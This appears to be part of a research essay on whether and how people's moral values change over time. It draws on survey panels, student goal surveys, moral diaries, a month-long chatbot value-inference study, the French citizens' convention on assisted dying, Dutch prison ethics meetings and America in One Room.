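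expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

Here *β* measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, *φ* is the second answer's share of that predictive weight, and *α* captures any shift of the whole sample. If *φ* is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people had settled dispositions, while a *φ* of 1 means that only the second answer matters. In the simplest case, where *β* is 1 and *α* is 0, a *φ* of 0.62 would give Ruth a predicted answer of 0.62 × 4 + 0.38 × 2 = 3.24, which is much closer to her average of 3 than to her latest answer of 4. If people answer at random, *β* is close to 0, and the best prediction for anyone is the sample average.

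### How much lasting change the panels contain

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of active updating for 75 of the 183 items. The other 108 showed some, but most values of *φ* across the whole set were between 0.5 and 0.6, and very few were close to 1. The 75 items do not all reflect firm convictions, since some are in that group because the answers were so erratic that neither earlier wave predicted much. Answers to questions about race were especially inconsistent.

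One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant from rape. Its *φ* was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all of them had settled dispositions, about half, or 129, would be expected to keep the new answer in the third wave, because someone who has said yes once and no once is equally likely to say either next. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

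That estimate is probably too low. Some of the people who really changed their minds are already among the 129, since the calculation treated all 257 as settled. Suppose instead that *n* people changed for good and all kept the new answer, while half of the others kept it by chance:

*n* + (257 − *n*) ÷ 2 = 147

This gives *n* = 37, or 1.6% of the sample, which is twice the published figure but still very small. The other 220 or so of the 257 changes would be passing influences or mistakes. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% of the sample for most items and below 5% for all items. Even if those figures were also doubled, most of the change between waves would not be lasting.

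The method can miss real change. Recording errors and misunderstood questions look like returns to a baseline. A shift that moves everyone the same way is absorbed into *α*. People who often change their minds and then change them back look merely inconsistent in the model. Taking part in a survey may also make some people think harder about a topic and others stick to what they said before, though Kiley and Vaisey argue that neither effect explains the overall pattern. They warn against drawing conclusions about lasting change from only two waves, because someone whose second answer differs from the first may later change back.

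Even a lasting change may have nothing to do with reflection. Kiley and Vaisey use "updating" for any move to a new baseline, whatever the reason. Their highest *φ* was for confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch, and almost all of the evidence came from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second waves. Those respondents could have applied the same standards to a different president. Churchgoing and gun ownership also changed in lasting ways, plausibly because new churchgoers make friends at church and new gun owners still have the gun.

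All six questions on gay rights showed active updating, so some people changed their views and kept the new ones. Kiley and Vaisey point to the intense public attention of those years and to politicians, including Obama, who publicly backed gay marriage. Some respondents may have weighed the arguments carefully, and others may have followed their party.

Views on legalising marijuana were also shifting in the country at the time, but few individuals made lasting changes. The shift came mainly from younger people with different views replacing older ones. A society can abandon a practice without many of its defenders changing their minds. This is a problem for anyone who treats moral history as a rough picture of what people would conclude on reflection, as Yudkowsky's examples of slavery and segregated buses may tempt us to do.

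### Whether four years is long enough

Age made a fairly consistent difference for 22 of the 108 items with signs of updating, and on most of these the change was concentrated among younger people. For general political outlook, trust in other people and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. Eight items showed the opposite pattern, among them whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear opinion on some of these questions until they have to face them. If so, a view may appear settled only because the person hasn't yet had to face the question.

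A four-year panel covers few of the events that could test whether personal culture is stable. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, argues that the impression of stability comes partly from such short panels, and that longer ones have found changes after major life transitions. He used six long-running panels to develop an account in which early experience has a lasting influence but people can continue to adapt. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, followed up Kiley and Vaisey's study with waves only three months apart, which they list as a limitation because the short gap makes change less likely.

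The two sides may also be answering different questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to a habit of testing whether people change instead of measuring how much. If everyone became slightly more tolerant between 25 and 45 while the differences between individuals remained large, almost everyone would have changed, yet a person's rank in tolerance at 45 would still depend mostly on their rank at 25. The paper proposes measuring what share of the systematic variation in a panel comes from change within people.

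This question is also more useful for studying idealized values. A small shift in adulthood could matter much more than a large one if the small shift came from reflection and the large one from a new job. The reflection may also have come earlier. In Kiley and Vaisey's model, respondents form their baseline before the first wave, and some may have done their hardest thinking at 17.

### What college students want from life

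Colby, who had led the 1983 analysis of Kohlberg's interviews, later studied students' goals instead of their stages of moral reasoning. Moral reasoning tends to become more sophisticated during college, but students do not necessarily become more committed to helping others. For *Enduring aspirations and moral learning* (2023), Colby, Le and Malin therefore asked 640 students at 11 American colleges and universities to describe an important life goal and why it mattered to them, first in the winter of 2018–2019 and again in the autumn of 2021. The written answers averaged about 11 words.

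Trained coders marked whether each student mentioned contributing to something beyond the self, such as helping others or supporting a family, and whether they mentioned fulfilment, such as happiness or a meaningful life. A student could mention both.

| Aim | In neither survey | Only in the first | Only in the second | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution beyond the self | 26.3% | 22.0% | 17.3% | 34.4% |
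| Fulfilment | 19.2% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Colby and colleagues had hoped that college would strengthen students' wish to contribute, but that wish became slightly less common. They emphasise how stable the students' aims were despite the pandemic. That is accurate for the group, where few categories of goals or reasons changed by more than two percentage points. It is less convincing for individuals, since about 39% of students either gained or lost the aim of contributing.

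The other 61% had matching answers, but many of these matches would occur by chance. Just over half the students mentioned contribution in each survey, so even if their two answers had been unrelated, about 50% would have matched. The correction for chance that Keswani and colleagues applied to their kidney data gives:

(0.606 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.21

The figure for fulfilment is 0.17. Both figures are close enough to 0, the chance level, that a student's first answer poorly predicts the second.

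The students' aims probably changed less than their answers did. The survey asked for one important goal, so a student who wanted both to cure a disease and to be happy might have written about either. The researchers also interviewed 54 students for about an hour each, and 32 of these completed the second survey. Of those who had not mentioned contribution in their short written answers, 55% did so in the interview. Of those who had mentioned it, 93% did so again. A student who left an earlier aim out of the second survey may therefore still have held it, and there was no third survey to show whether the aim reappeared.

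The interviews better illustrate how an aim might change for a reason. One man had arrived at university planning to go into business. He then took a course on pig farms and other large-scale industry and their effects on nearby people and wildlife. He lost interest in making money for its own sake, and by the time of his interview he was studying environmental and urban planning. This is close to a textbook case of reflective change, though he was describing it afterwards and also credited a favourite professor. The evidence would be stronger alongside what he wrote in the first survey, before he knew how things would turn out.

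Of the 1,500 students whose first answers the researchers had coded, 57% were missing from the second round. Colby and colleagues found that the first answers of the students who stayed differed from the full group's by no more than two percentage points in any category. So the students who stayed had started out much like the rest, but their aims may have developed differently afterwards from those of the students who left.

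### Why age, events and schooling are hard to separate from reflection

Years of observation can show whether a new view lasts, whether people tend to move in the same direction, and what happens when they face a question in their own lives. To attribute any of this to reflection, researchers would have to rule out other influences during those years.

One difficulty is separating what sociologists call the effects of age, period (events that affect everyone at a certain time) and cohort (the generation a person belongs to). As Vaisey told a seminar reported by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023), any two of these determine the third, because age is the current year minus the year of birth. A man followed from 1956 to 1977 gets 21 years older while the country goes through the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, so his answers alone can't separate the effects of aging from the effects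 of those events.

Comparing age groups helps a little. Kohlberg's 13-year-olds were about 17 in 1960, and his 10-year-olds were about 18 in 1964. If the younger group reasoned differently at nearly the same age, ageing would be an unlikely explanation. The difference could still come from the events of those four years, from having grown up slightly later, or, with so few boys in each group, from chance.

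Schooling is even harder to separate from reflection, because it can cause reflection. Researchers could adjust their results for years of education, but if the course on industrial farming made the student think, the adjustment would remove some of the reflection they wanted to measure. Without the adjustment, they might mistake a habit of writing what professors like for moral insight. A comparison with people of the same age who never went to college would help, though they would differ from students in other ways, and Colby and colleagues followed only students. Repeated surveys of professional philosophers have a similar problem, since philosophers also age and follow the fashions of their field while they think.

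Better records of people's reasons may be more useful than better statistics. In the last three waves of Kohlberg's study, interviewers asked participants how they interpreted their own earlier responses. If a man of 30 reads what he said at 16 and can explain where the argument goes wrong, that is some evidence that he changed his mind through reasoning. But he may have picked up his new view from friends and made up the reasons afterward, and an interviewer who sees him every four years has little chance of detecting this.

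## Diaries and month-long conversations about values

Diary researchers avoid the long gaps between panel waves by collecting reports within hours or days, while the person may still be undecided. A recent study replaced the diary with a chatbot, on the theory that people reveal what matters to them when they talk about their day.

### How experience sampling works

In experience sampling, participants' phones prompt them several times a day to answer a few short questions about what has just happened and how they feel. The prompts often come at random times, so participants can't choose convenient moments to report. In other diaries, participants write an entry at a set time, such as every Friday, or whenever a certain kind of event occurs. Weekly entries can be longer but rely more on memory, and event-based diaries miss events the writer doesn't notice. *The Role of Emotional Granularity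 in Critical Reflexivity* says two weeks is generally an adequate length for a diary and that asking for more frequent entries yields less material.

Because each participant reports many times, researchers can compare people with themselves. Suppose Maria's happiness is usually about 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and Tom's is usually about 0. Maria often helps people and Tom rarely does. If we pooled their reports, helping would seem to make people happier, even if it made no difference to either of them. Subtracting each person's own average solves this problem:

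deviation = this report − the person's average report

If Maria's mood is no higher after she helps someone than at other times, helping does not explain her good mood. The method removes steady differences between people, but not everything that varies within a day, such as a free afternoon that might make Maria both happier and more helpful.

### Three days of moral events

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. If so, they described it in their own words. They also rated their happiness and sense of purpose.

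Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% mentioned a moral or immoral event. That is about three events per person, but the true number was higher because the signals covered at most 15 hours of the three days. Half of the events concerned care or harm, 14% fairness and 13% honesty. The researchers started from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. They had to add categories for honesty and self-discipline, which the theory lacked and which research based only on dilemmas about gas leaks and kidneys would also miss.

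Happiness was most strongly associated with being treated well or badly, and a sense of purpose with doing good or bad. Religious and nonreligious people reported doing moral and immoral things about equally often, but religious people felt more guilt and embarrassment after their own immoral acts. People who behave alike may therefore differ in how much a lapse troubles them, and perhaps in how likely they are to think about it afterwards.

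Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who had been treated well were more likely than average to report doing something good later the same day. People who had done something good were more likely to report doing something immoral later that day and less likely to report another good deed, a pattern psychologists call moral licensing. If reporting a good deed had simply made people watch their own conduct more closely, they should have reported more good deeds as well as more bad ones. The effect of being treated well is easier to explain away, because a day with considerate friends offers more chances both to receive kindness and to return it.

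Neither pattern requires a change in values. A woman who helps a colleague move house in the morning and lies to her sister in the evening probably still disapproves of lying when she does it.

Diaries can also reveal values that people act on but might not endorse. *Moral punishment in everyday life*, a related field study by Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues, found that people's desire to punish was weaker the closer they were to the wrongdoer and stronger the closer they were to the victim. Most people would defend some loyalty to friends, but many would probably object to a judge who sentenced this way. A researcher who inferred people's idealized values directly from their diaries might include a bias those people would reject on reflection.

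### Ten leaders and their weekly conflicts

Three days is often too short to follow a moral problem from beginning to end. For *Moral Conflicts as a Motor of Moral Identity Development at Work*, Huhtala and Kunnen (2019) asked leaders in daycare, health care, youth work and other services of a Finnish municipal organisation to describe a moral conflict at work every week for 16 weeks. They defined this as a situation in which the leaders did not know what was right, or felt unable to do it, and invited them to say what they thought and felt and how it ended.

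Huhtala and Kunnen sorted the stories by how the leader responded. They give a total of 56 stories, but their counts for individual leaders add up to 58, which break down as follows:

| Response | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's values and acting on them, or reinterpreting the situation to fit them | 36 | A school leader keeps a pupil in a small group, although it costs the employer much more |
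| Adjusting one's outlook or behaviour | 4 | A leader wonders whether employees' mentoring groups would do better without him |
| Withdrawing | 3 | A leader postpones a difficult talk with an employee |
| Still unresolved | 15 | A leader asks whether she was right to intervene over an employee's long sick leave |

Even the four stories of adjustment did not explicitly describe a change in values. Huhtala and Kunnen suggest that 16 weeks may have been too short, or that people need several intense conflicts before they revise a commitment.

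The entries are more useful for showing how doubt begins. One leader couldn't decide whether to dismiss a temporary worker who was struggling and putting a strain on a tired team. She then worried that she was giving the worker extra time because she didn't want to admit a mistake. After thinking about it, she rejected that explanation, because she believed she could admit to being fallible. In an interview two years later, she might have mentioned only her decision.

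Diarists also record their excuses. The same leader believed that everyone should be able to apply for open jobs, but she planned to fill two positions without a formal recruitment process. She listed the practical advantages and wrote that she justified the decision "mostly to myself". A reader cannot be sure whether she was weighing reasons or trying to excuse what she already wanted to do.

All the leaders who adjusted their outlook or behaviour had also written at least one entry that questioned their own view and accepted that another might be equally good. This fits the idea that self-criticism makes people more ready to change, but the coding may have created part of the association. Huhtala and Kunnen defined the most self-critical level of awareness as including a potential for change, so a story about changing one's approach was more likely to be coded at that level.

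Of the 13 leaders who kept diaries, three contributed only once and were left out of the analysis. The other ten sent about 35% of the possible entries, with individual rates ranging from 13% to 81%. The missing weeks are unlikely to be random. Huhtala and Kunnen note that people may find it easier to write about a conflict they tackled than one they avoided, which could explain why the diaries so rarely described withdrawal.

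The weekly question also asked for an experience from that week, so nobody systematically returned to the 15 unresolved conflicts. Researchers could easily fix this by showing writers an old entry after a month and asking what happened and whether they still saw it the same way.

### A month of chatting with Day

For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people, aged 23 on average, chat with a bot called Day. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a good friend and bring up new topics, but their instructions did not mention values. On average, participants completed 8.5 sessions over 24 days and sent 159 messages, though one person finished in a week and another took more than seven weeks.

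They also filled in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which contains 57 short descriptions of what matters to someone. They rated how well each one fitted them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three descriptions measure each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the same 57 items on their behalf, with a written reason for every answer. Participants examined the results in a long interview.

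On average, the model's rating matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people choosing at random from six options would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Real ratings also tend to cluster, which makes close matches even more likely.

Yun and colleagues also report a measure that penalises larger misses more heavily, with 0 again meaning chance level. The 19 figures average about 0.25, ranging from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for the freedom to develop one's own ideas. For the latter, 75% of the model's ratings were within one point, but this can happen if nearly everyone gives similar ratings and the model does too. Its ratings would then reflect what young people generally say about this value, but not how they differ.

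The two sets of value scores correlated at about 0.58. Part of this correlation may come from priorities that most people share, such as caring more about friends and family than about power. A fairer test would compare the model with a guess based on the average participant, to see what the month of conversation added.

When participants compared charts of the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from the questionnaire. In another blind test, the model answered questions in the participant's voice, including what the wealthy owe society. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on the chats averaged 77%, and those based only on the questionnaire scores averaged 73%. So several hours of conversation had only a small advantage over a 20-minute questionnaire,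 even though the ratings covered tone as well as opinion and the chats contained the participant's own phrases.

Neither profile was meant to capture idealized values. Participants were told to answer the questionnaire "based on who you are, not who you'd like to be". They completed it only once, so the study cannot show whether a month of conversation changed anyone's values.

### When participants argued back and when they gave in

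Some of the model's mistakes came from inferring too much from small details. It gave one man a low score for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab, but he had given himself 5 out of 6. Another man enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react, and the model interpreted this as a desire for power over people. A woman described herself as shy and easily embarrassed, so the model rated avoiding public shame as very important to her, although she said she didn't care much what other people thought.

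The model also treated not mentioning a subject as a sign of not caring about it. One participant had given 5 out of 6 to wanting his country to be secure and stable. The subject never came up in his chats, so the model gave it 2 and explained, in his voice, that he didn't really think about it. He read this and agreed. The fluent explanation seems to have persuaded him to abandon his own answer, even though a person can value a stable country without discussing it with a chatbot, just as healthy people may rarely talk about their health.

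Other concessions were more reasonable. Another participant realised that she had misread some questions about leadership, so the model's rating corrected an error in her answers. A third had rated care for nature 5, and the model rated it 2. She accepted the discrepancy as fair because, although she cared about nature, she did little to protect it. Noticing that difference could begin reflection, but it doesn't show that her original answer was wrong. She might conclude that she cares less than she thought, or that she ought to do more.

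By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that such judgements may reflect how persuasive the explanations were. They suggest that chatbots should present reasons for and against each conclusion, along with the messages it is based on. Researchers could also test persuasion by showing some participants well-written explanations for deliberately wrong scores. If people accepted these nearly as often as genuine explanations, their agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy.

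### What keeping a record does to the person who keeps it

Keeping a diary can change the person who keeps it. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, in *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, found signs that frequent questions about daily life altered people's feelings, their awareness of emotions and how they responded. In *Electronic diary assessment of pain-related variables* (2005), 71 patients with chronic jaw pain made entries three times a day for about two weeks, and 73% said afterwards that the assessment had affected them. These studies did not concern moral views, but a moral diary could have similar effects. A leader who must describe a moral conflict every Friday may start looking for one earlier in the week. Huhtala and Kunnen suggest that their questionnaire may have worked as a "mini intervention" by giving leaders a chance to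 think.

For research on idealized values, this is only partly a fault. If writing about a lie makes someone reconsider how she treats her clients, the diary has helped her reflect. But this doesn't show that she would have reconsidered without the diary.

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a diary can, because it replies. Unlike the chatbots in some later experiments, Day was not built to change anyone's moral views, but it told one participant that they had become so good at reading what others wanted that they had lost touch with their own preferences. If the participant accepted this and repeated it, the model that later analyzed the chats might count it as evidence of their values and include Day's interpretation in their profile.

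A month of conversation doesn't necessarily include any moral reflection, either. Participants discussed Thai food, video games and laundry. Some also raised harder questions, such as how to act towards people whose values they could not accept, or whether to take a well-paid finance job that they wouldn't enjoy but that might fund environmental work. Day's instructions to keep bringing up new topics probably discouraged them from discussing such questions for long.

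### Separating recording from reflecting

Researchers could test whether reflection has any effect beyond that of keeping a record by randomly assigning people to three groups. All three would answer the same moral questions at the beginning and end. The first group would keep no diary. The second would record only the facts of one moral event a week, such as who was involved and what happened. The third would record the same facts and then consider whether they had acted well, what someone who disagreed would say and what else they could have done. *The use of reflective diaries in end of life training programmes* describes a diary form like the third group's for volunteers, which has them record what happened, then what sense they could make of it and what they might have done differently.

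The second and third groups should spend equal time writing. In *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing*, some participants spent five minutes answering neutral questions about an upsetting experience, such as the date and the day of the week. A recording group could fill its extra minutes the same way.

The comparison would then be simple:

effect of recording = changed answers in the recording group − changed answers in the group without a diary

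added effect of reflecting = changed answers in the reflecting group − changed answers in the recording group

Suppose 20% of the people without a diary give a different answer at the end, compared with 26% of those who only record and 38% of those who also reflect. Recording would account for 6 percentage points and reflecting for another 12. The changes in the first group would include those caused by noise and by events in the news. Asking again a few months later would show how many of the new answers lasted.

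This design would probably underestimate the effect of reflection, because someone who writes down every week that she misled a client will think about it even if nobody asks her to. The reflective questions could also sway people, since "What else could you have done?" implies that they should have done something else. Researchers could instead ask half the reflecting group to explain why they would do the same again. Reflective entries take more effort, so more people may give up on them. Researchers should therefore try to question everyone again at the end, including those who stopped writing.

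## Groups that deliberate together over months

Unlike a diarist, who mostly reflects alone, a member of a group that keeps meeting can hear facts she lacks and objections she wouldn't have thought of, and she has the weeks between meetings to consider them. The other members can also wear her down. A French citizens' convention on assisted dying and a series of ethics meetings for Dutch prison staff each lasted months. America in One Room, a political discussion, took only a few days, but researchers questioned the participants and a control group again a year later.

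### The French convention on the end of life

In 2022 the French prime minister asked a group of citizens whether the country's rules on end-of-life care suited the situations people face or should change. A 2016 law already gave patients the right to deep sedation until death if they had an incurable illness, were close to death and were suffering in a way that treatment could not relieve. The law allowed neither assisted suicide, in which the patient takes a lethal drug, nor euthanasia, in which someone else gives it.

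The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly, ran the convention. According to CESE's final report, recruiters rang randomly generated telephone numbers and chose people to reflect France's diversity in sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Citizens' Convention in France 2022–2023* notes that 185 people began and one left because of work. The other 184 met in Paris for nine three-day sessions between December 2022 and April 2023. They received a stipend and their expenses, which may help explain why so few left. Far more people dropped out of Keswani's kidney study, which involved only five short sessions.

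The members were still not representative of the French population. Managers and professionals made up 18% of the convention but 10% of the population, according to Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury, in *Un débat respectueux, nuancé et productif entre citoyens est possible*, an evaluation that CESE commissioned. Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro, in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023)*, also found too many highly educated people and too few from disadvantaged groups. The organisers had tried to correct this by using the charity ATD Quart Monde, rather than the lottery, to recruit six members living in severe poverty, according to a parliamentary record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2024).

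The first two sessions introduced the subject, the next four were for deliberation, and the last three were for refining the conclusions. Nearly 70 people addressed the members, including Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Protestant and Orthodox leaders, philosophers, nurses, and doctors who treat pain that resists medication. Speakers from Belgium, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Quebec and Oregon described practice abroad. The head of an association that campaigns for assisted dying debated the head of the French palliative care society. Fact-checkers were available, and some members arranged their own visits to palliative care units.

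### From the first votes to the last

The members voted repeatedly. On 18 December 2022 they chose ten themes to work on, as CESE recorded at the time. On 19 February 2023, at the end of the deliberation phase, nearly 75% of the 167 members present supported some form of assisted dying, according to vie-publique.fr's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023). Le Quotidien du Médecin reports 72% support for assisted suicide and 66% for euthanasia.

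When the convention's members voted again in early March, the share voting "no" to assisted dying rose from 19% to 24%, according to Alliance VITA's *Citizens' Convention 7th Session*. Alliance VITA campaigns against euthanasia, but it takes these figures from a journalist at the newspaper La Croix. In the final report, 76% were in favour and 23% against. Members adopted the report on 2 April, according to CESE's *La Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie conclut ses travaux* (2023), with 92% approving it.

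The majority disagreed about what to allow:

| Form of assisted dying | Support in the final report |
|---|---|
| Assisted suicide or euthanasia, as the patient prefers | 40% |
| Assisted suicide, with euthanasia only as an exception | 28% |
| Assisted suicide only | 10% |
| Euthanasia only | 3% |

These figures add up to 81%, more than the 76% who wanted to open access. Either attendance changed between the votes, or some members who had not voted "yes" still chose the form they found least objectionable.

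Supporters of assisted dying appealed to freedom of choice and to the limits of sedation. Most wanted access to depend on medical criteria, though 22% of members would have required only that the patient wanted to die and was of sound mind. Opponents argued that France should first apply the 2016 law properly, because few people knew about it and many regions lacked palliative care. They also feared for people who are dependent or disabled. Some of this disagreement is about facts. If palliative care became available everywhere and requests for assisted dying hardly fell, an opponent who had relied on the argument about the 2016 law would have a reason to reconsider.

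Participants agreed far more about care. Almost all (97%) thought end-of-life support needed to improve, and 94% voted to expand palliative care at home. But they were still divided on assisted dying for minors after four months of shared information and argument.

### Whether the members changed their minds

The published votes are totals, so they don't show which members changed their minds. Researchers who observed the convention gave the members three questionnaires, one after each phase. The first came after six days of talks and hearings, too late to record what they thought when they arrived.

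One of the observers, Baptiste Bayon, compared members' views on assisted dying near the beginning and at the end. His abstract in Logiques de l'Agir's *Résumés des interventions* (2024) suggests that the changes came from undecided members making a choice, rather than from supporters and opponents changing sides. The votes fit this account, since the share of those present who chose neither "yes" nor "no" fell from about 6% in February to 1% in the final vote. "Yes" gained about one percentage point and "no" gained four. But 17 members missed the February vote, and their return alone could have produced a shift of this size.

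Members' own accounts suggest that their views changed more. Hoibian and colleagues surveyed 123 of them, and over half said they had changed their minds about the prime minister's question during the convention. About a quarter had settled their view in the first phase, nearly half during deliberation, and 22% only while the convention was finalising its report. The two findings are compatible, because the prime minister's question was much broader than whether to allow assisted dying. A member might support assisted dying throughout but abandon the idea that it should be available without medical conditions. The survey also relied on memory, and after giving 27 days to the question, members may have wanted to believe that deliberation had changed their views.

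Hoibian and colleagues also compared the members with the public. In a national survey, more than 80% of people supported assisted suicide for very old people with an incurable illness, a little above the convention's 76% for assisted dying. But 56% of the public would have allowed it for any adult able to choose freely, whatever their health, while only 22% of the members favoured unconditional access. Months of hearing from doctors and families may have made the members more cautious. They may also have been more cautious from the start, as Hoibian and colleagues acknowledge, and the questions differed. The organisers could have separated these explanations by asking all the members the survey question before the first session.

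### Ten meetings about dilemmas at work

Moral case deliberation takes up a different case at each meeting. It began in health care to help professionals with moral problems in their own work. In the Dutch project, 16 teams from three prisons held 148 sessions between September 2017 and February 2020, about nine per team. Each team aimed for ten sessions in 12 to 18 months, with the same two facilitators and the same procedure (the dilemma method) each time.

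Suppose Karim, a prison officer, finds a forbidden phone in a cell, and the prisoner says he uses it to call his dying mother. After an introduction, Karim tells his colleagues what happened. The group then states the moral question and the dilemma, including the downside of each option. The prisoner may lose his last conversations with his mother if Karim reports the phone, but not reporting it breaks a rule that protects everyone in the building. Karim's colleagues ask him factual questions until they can imagine themselves in his place.

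Next, the group lists the people involved and what each of them values. The prisoner cares about his mother, Karim cares about compassion and safety, and his manager cares about equal treatment. The group looks for alternatives, such as arranging official calls. Each participant then decides individually what would be right, which value supports that choice, which value it sacrifices and how to limit the damage. They compare their answers and examine the differences only after everyone has decided. The session ends with conclusions and an evaluation.

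The individual choice is useful for studying reflection because participants make it before they compare answers. An officer who thinks Karim should report the phone has to commit to that answer before she learns that everyone else disagrees. If she wrote down a second answer after the discussion and a third a month later, researchers could see whether she had changed her mind, why, and whether the change lasted.

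The project mostly measured how staff rated the meetings, not whether their values changed. Staff completed 871 evaluation forms after 131 of the sessions, and 149 more after a whole series. The ratings were positive overall but differed significantly between professions. This is good evidence that staff found the meetings worthwhile, but people can enjoy a discussion without changing their values. The project also dropped one team that wanted ordinary team meetings instead, and changed some facilitators after interim feedback. These were sensible ways to help the staff, but they may have made the final ratings more favourable.

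Huysentruyt, Schaap and colleagues (2023), in *Contribution of moral case deliberations to the Moral Craftmanship of prison staff*, looked beyond satisfaction to the effect of the series on "moral craftsmanship", roughly the skill of dealing well with moral questions at work. They treated the three prisons as an intervention group. Comparing these with other prisons can help remove the effects of national events, but not of differences that existed beforehand. For example, staff whose managers make time for ten ethics meetings may already discuss their work more openly.

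Even a large gain in moral craftsmanship would be only indirect evidence about idealized values. Karim may become better at noticing whom his decision affects and at explaining it to a colleague, but still give safety the same weight as before. The skill should make his later conclusions more trustworthy, but researchers would know those conclusions only if they recorded them.

### A year after America in One Room

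Neither project shows whether changes that people make while deliberating together last after they go home. America in One Room, a much shorter event, tested this. In October 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent four days in Dallas discussing politics (Ms. Magazine, *A Year-Long Experiment Attempted to See if Americans Can Agree on Politics*, 2020). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues asked them about five major issues before and after the event, and put the same questions to a control group that stayed at home (*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization*). Over the weekend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on policy and became less hostile to each other.

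The researchers questioned both groups again about a year later. They needed the control group because the months in between included the start of the pandemic and a presidential campaign. If both groups had changed in the same way, the cause would probably have been those events rather than the weekend in Dallas.

According to PolicyEd, an educational site on public policy, participants had largely returned to their earlier policy views and feelings about the other party, but their increased civic engagement lasted. Participants who had known or cared little about politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress, to think their own opinions deserved a hearing, and to vote. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* also reports large effects on turnout and voting behaviour nearly a year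 later.

The return to old opinions resembles what Kiley and Vaisey found in their panels, where few changed answers reflected a lasting change of view. The weekend may have been a passing outside influence. For example, a voter may have softened towards the other party because she liked the members she met at dinner, then hardened again when she saw only its politicians on television.

But she may also have heard a good argument in Dallas and forgotten it. Back home she would have heard mostly from her own side for a year, during an election campaign, so she had more time to form her later view but didn't necessarily reflect on it better. The follow-up is strong evidence that a few days of discussion do not usually produce lasting changes in policy views, but it doesn't show that people's original views were closer to what they would value after long and careful thought.

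The French members had 27 days instead of four, and weeks to test their new opinions on friends and family, so we might expect those opinions to last longer. To find out, researchers would need to question the members again after a year or two, along with similar people who had not attended.

### Conformity and the organisers' framing

A group can change people's answers without giving them better reasons. In 2005, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein brought together residents of two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative. People discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and people in each group agreed more with one another, even when they answered anonymously. A secret ballot would not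 have prevented this shift, because people had privately adopted their group's view.

Groups with more varied members and trained moderators seem to behave differently. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined small-group discussions from 21 Deliberative Polls, the format used in Dallas. They compared opinions before and after discussion for 2,601 group-issue pairs. Members showed no strong or regular tendency to become more alike, move to an extreme or adopt the views of the more socially advantaged. They showed only slight tendencies to become more alike and more moderate. Fishkin invented the format, so he isn't a disinterested judge of it, but the study provides far more evidence than one experiment in two cities can. Both findings can be right, because the Colorado groups heard few opposing arguments.

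The French organisers also tried to prevent conformity by mixing the working groups at random. When members with minority views complained that nobody was listening, the organisers added "opinion groups" in which people who broadly agreed could develop their case. In Hoibian's survey, 57% thought these groups had encouraged debate and 27% thought they had limited the clash of views. The final report includes thanks to the majority for giving the minority half the speaking time and half the space. Hoibian and colleagues identify this minority as the 22% who wanted unconditional access. That can't be right, because those members were among the 76% who supported assisted dying, and the thanks make much more sense coming from the opponents.

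Individual members could still dominate. Of those surveyed, 53% thought the facilitators had largely helped the least confident to speak, while 40% thought they had only partly succeeded. One member complained that "leaders" had drowned out people less sure of their opinions. Undecided members have the most to gain from voicing half-formed thoughts, but they are also the easiest to talk over.

The organisers' influence is harder to detect, because it can push every group in the same direction. Luskin's comparison of small groups would not show the effect of a slanted briefing that everyone had read. In an abstract from the same collection as Bayon's, Chloé Santoro, another observer of the French convention, concluded from case studies that the timing and design of the votes had partly steered the deliberation and its results.

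The report's voting records show how much the choice of proposal could matter. Public spending on palliative care was about €3 per person a year. When members voted on raising this to an unspecified higher minimum, 88% were in favour. When the proposal named a minimum of €15, 51% were in favour, short of the roughly two-thirds required for inclusion among the convention's collective proposals, and almost a quarter abstained. Both results may reflect what members sincerely thought, but an organiser who held only one of these votes would have reported either overwhelming agreement or a bare majority, depending on the proposal.

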